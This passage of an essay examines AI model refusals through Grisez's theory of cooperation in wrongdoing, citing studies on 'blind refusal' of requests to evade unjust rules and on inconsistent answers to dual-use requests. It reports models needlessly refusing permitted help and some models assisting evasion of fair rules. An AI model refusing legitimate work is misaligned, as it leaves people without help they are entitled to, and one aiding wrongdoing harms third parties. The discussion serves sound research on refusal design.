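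Helping with a safer version of the task worked much better, and it is close to Grisez's advice to look for another way of serving the same good purpose. Someone who asks how to track another adult's phone can instead learn how to find a tracker on her own phone. The test is more likely to do good if an assistant uses it to find a different answer than if it treats "remote" as permission to discuss anything in outline.

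Other failures in the study come more from inconsistency than from the choice of which requests to refuse. When the researchers compared five wordings of the same dual-use request, the models answered all five safely only 53 per cent of the time and all five unsafely 21 per cent of the time. In the remaining quarter of cases, the safety of the answer depended on the wording. The cooperation test gives the same verdict for all five, because rewording the request changes neither the user's purpose nor the steps he has left. But a model can apply the test as inconsistently as any other rule.

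Uppaal and colleagues also showed the models the prompts they had answered unsafely, without their answers, and asked what kind of response was appropriate. Some models mostly recommended a full answer, so they had failed to identify the risk. Requiring these models to list what a wrongdoer could do with the answer might help. GPT-5.4 more often recommended a limited answer or a refusal, although it had just failed to give one. A better rule won't do much for a model that can already identify the right response but doesn't produce it.

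### Rules that it isn't wrong to break

Some users do want to break a rule, but the rule doesn't deserve their obedience. Pattison and colleagues use the term "blind refusal" for cases where an assistant declines to help such people without considering whether the rule is defensible. Their examples include a journalist working under authoritarian censorship and a tenant subject to a housing policy that discriminates against families.

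The researchers used a Google model to write 1,290 requests for help with getting around a rule. In most of them there was a strong reason not to follow the rule, because the authority was illegitimate, the rule was unjust or absurd, someone was applying it unfairly, or the user had a compelling case for an exception. A control group of requests concerned fair rules. The authorities ranged from national governments to landlords, schools and sports clubs. Automated checks removed any case in which a politically moderate, impartial person wouldn't immediately see the injustice, and two human reviewers later approved 98 per cent of a sample of 200.

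The researchers sent the requests to 18 model versions from seven families. GPT-5.4 then sorted the answers without being shown which model had written each one. When the rule didn't deserve obedience, the models declined to help in 14,650 of 19,430 answers, or 75.4 per cent. They helped in the other 24.6 per cent, compared with 4.2 per cent for requests to evade fair rules, so they distinguished between the two to some extent.

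Dangerous content explains only some of the refusals. An automated check found that 57 per cent of the requests called for knowledge that could be harmful in itself, such as how to break into computers. The models still refused the other requests 59.6 per cent of the time.

The headline figure probably overstates the number of needless refusals, though. Pattison and colleagues counted an answer as declining if it offered sympathy, general information or legal routes but left the user unable to do what she had asked. They also wrote the requests so that only help with evading the rule would satisfy the user. But it is useful for a tenant to learn how to challenge a discriminatory policy, and a lesser answer of that kind can be the right one under the last question of the cooperation test.

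Under the test, breaking a rule is not enough to justify a refusal, because cooperation requires a wrong and breaking a rule is not always wrong. Grisez himself admires Thomas More and John Fisher, who defied King Henry VIII. If the journalist does nothing wrong by evading the censor, an assistant that helps her isn't cooperating in a wrong, so it doesn't need to judge how close its help is to her act.

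The assistant does have to believe her. The researchers made sure that a careful reader could tell from each request alone that the rule didn't deserve obedience, but a real tenant may leave out the landlord's side of the story. Anyone can type that a rule is unjust, just as anyone can claim to be a nurse. A plausible account should be enough for a dispute about a housing association's rules, but not for someone who wants to disable a safety system because he considers the regulations absurd.

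Simply making models more willing to help wouldn't solve the problem. Grok-4 helped with 58 per cent of the requests to evade bad rules, while no version of GPT-5.4 helped with more than 11 per cent. But Grok-4 also helped with a third of the requests to evade fair rules.

The models can also recognize that a rule is questionable. They discussed whether the rule deserved obedience in 57.5 per cent of their answers about bad rules, but they usually declined anyway. Human reviewers thought GPT-5.4 credited answers with such discussion too readily, so the true figure is probably lower. The cooperation test would reduce these refusals only if the assistant had to act on its conclusion and not treat a rule it judged unjust as a reason to refuse.

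### Refusals that the test could add

If the test covers petty wrongs, it could easily cause more needless refusals than it removes. Applied strictly, it forbids help with any lie, and people often ask assistants for help with small ones, such as thanks for an unwanted present or a cover story for a surprise party. Suppose, for illustration, that out of every 10,000 requests an assistant needlessly refuses 10, the test would eliminate half of those refusals, and another 50 requests involve a harmless lie. Needless refusals would then rise from 10 to 55. A developer has to leave such lies off its list of wrongs for the test to reduce needless refusals.

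A cautious assistant could also classify most practical answers as proximate help, because almost any answer can be linked to some harm and theologians disagree about which help is proximate. It would then demand a grave reason from people who never thought they needed one, such as a man asking how to sharpen a kitchen knife.

Grisez warns in *Formal and Material Cooperation in Others' Wrongdoing* that trying to avoid all cooperation can conflict with a person's duties. He considers nuclear deterrence evil, for example, but holds that people are still obliged to pay the taxes that help fund it. A developer can prevent most of these refusals by having the assistant identify a likely wrong before it considers how close its help would be to that wrong.

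But some of Grisez's considerations could make an assistant stricter. He imagines junior doctors who must either help with procedures they believe to be wrong or give up their careers. Even if their help would otherwise be acceptable, he says, their example might lead colleagues who could more easily refuse to help too, and that might be enough to rule it out. A developer that reasoned this way could have its assistant refuse harmless requests because of how the answers might look to others. It already has a motive to do this, because it wants to protect its reputation.

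Taking stated purposes seriously can also lead to needless refusals, because people exaggerate. A woman might say she will kill her brother if he eats her lunch again, and ask how to put a lock on the fridge. Read literally, this is a murder threat, but an assistant has to recognize the exaggeration as another person would.

### Whose list of wrongs?

The test assesses the degree of help someone gives to a wrong act, but someone first has to decide which acts are wrong. Grisez relies on Catholic teaching, which condemns contraception and sterilisation. An assistant that used the same list of wrongs would have to refuse to write a clinic's surgical checklist for sterilisations, because Grisez considers it formal cooperation to ensure that such operations succeed. It would also need a proportionate reason before explaining to a couple how to use a contraceptive. Most people who ask about these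 things see nothing wrong in them, so for them the test would create a large new class of needless refusals in a field where Anthropic has been trying to reduce them.

A list taken from the law would avoid that problem in most countries, but it would make blind refusal a policy. The assistant would refuse to help the journalist because censorship is the law where she lives. It would also have no grounds to refuse help with legal cruelty, such as a plan to humiliate a former friend in front of her family.

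Curran proposed a way for Catholics to keep their list and still refuse less often. In a case of his that Grisez quotes, a doctor believes that contraceptive sterilisation is wrong, but his patient sincerely believes that it is right. Curran concluded that because the patient has no bad will, the doctor can perform the operation as a service to which the patient has a right. He made an exception for acts that violate public order or injure innocent third parties, and he counted abortion among these.

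Grisez replies that the doctor would be acting against his own conscience, whatever his patient believed. He adds that a patient's good faith can even be a reason not to help, because sincere people are often ready to correct a mistake and declining can be a way of respecting their consciences.

Grisez is right about the doctor. Curran's proposal would also be hard for an assistant to apply, because the assistant would have to judge the sincerity of people it can't see. Paul may sincerely think that his aunt's savings belong to him. On Curran's view, only the exception for innocent third parties protects Ruth.

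That exception points to a simpler solution, a narrower list that people of different beliefs can share. It would include injuries to others, such as violence, theft, fraud, threats, stalking and the abuse of children, and leave out contraception and sterilisation. Grisez's objection to Curran doesn't affect a developer that sees nothing wrong with sterilisation, because helping with it doesn't go against the developer's conscience. A Catholic hospital could give its assistant a longer list, as long as it told patients about it so that they could ask elsewhere. Curran's exception for public order should stay off the shared list, since a censor would say that the journalist violates public order.

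A developer could decide what belongs on the list by adapting the check that Pattison and colleagues used to select unjust rules. An act would be listed if a moderate, impartial person would immediately agree that it wrongs somebody. This would include fraud but exclude most small social lies.

But moderate people can be badly wrong. Grisez mentions slave owners who sincerely thought slavery justifiable. A list that reflected the moderate opinion of their society might have left slavery out, and an assistant that used that list would have helped recapture people who escaped. A developer should therefore also consider how each act looks to those who suffer it, as Grisez's use of the Golden Rule requires.

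Abortion remains a problem even for the narrower list, because people disagree about whether it injures an innocent third party. A developer takes a side whether it includes abortion or leaves it out. The developer could follow each country's law on this one question, but then its assistant would refuse to help a woman get around a ban she considers unjust. Pattison and colleagues tested only rules whose injustice was obvious, so their results don't show whether that refusal would be needless.
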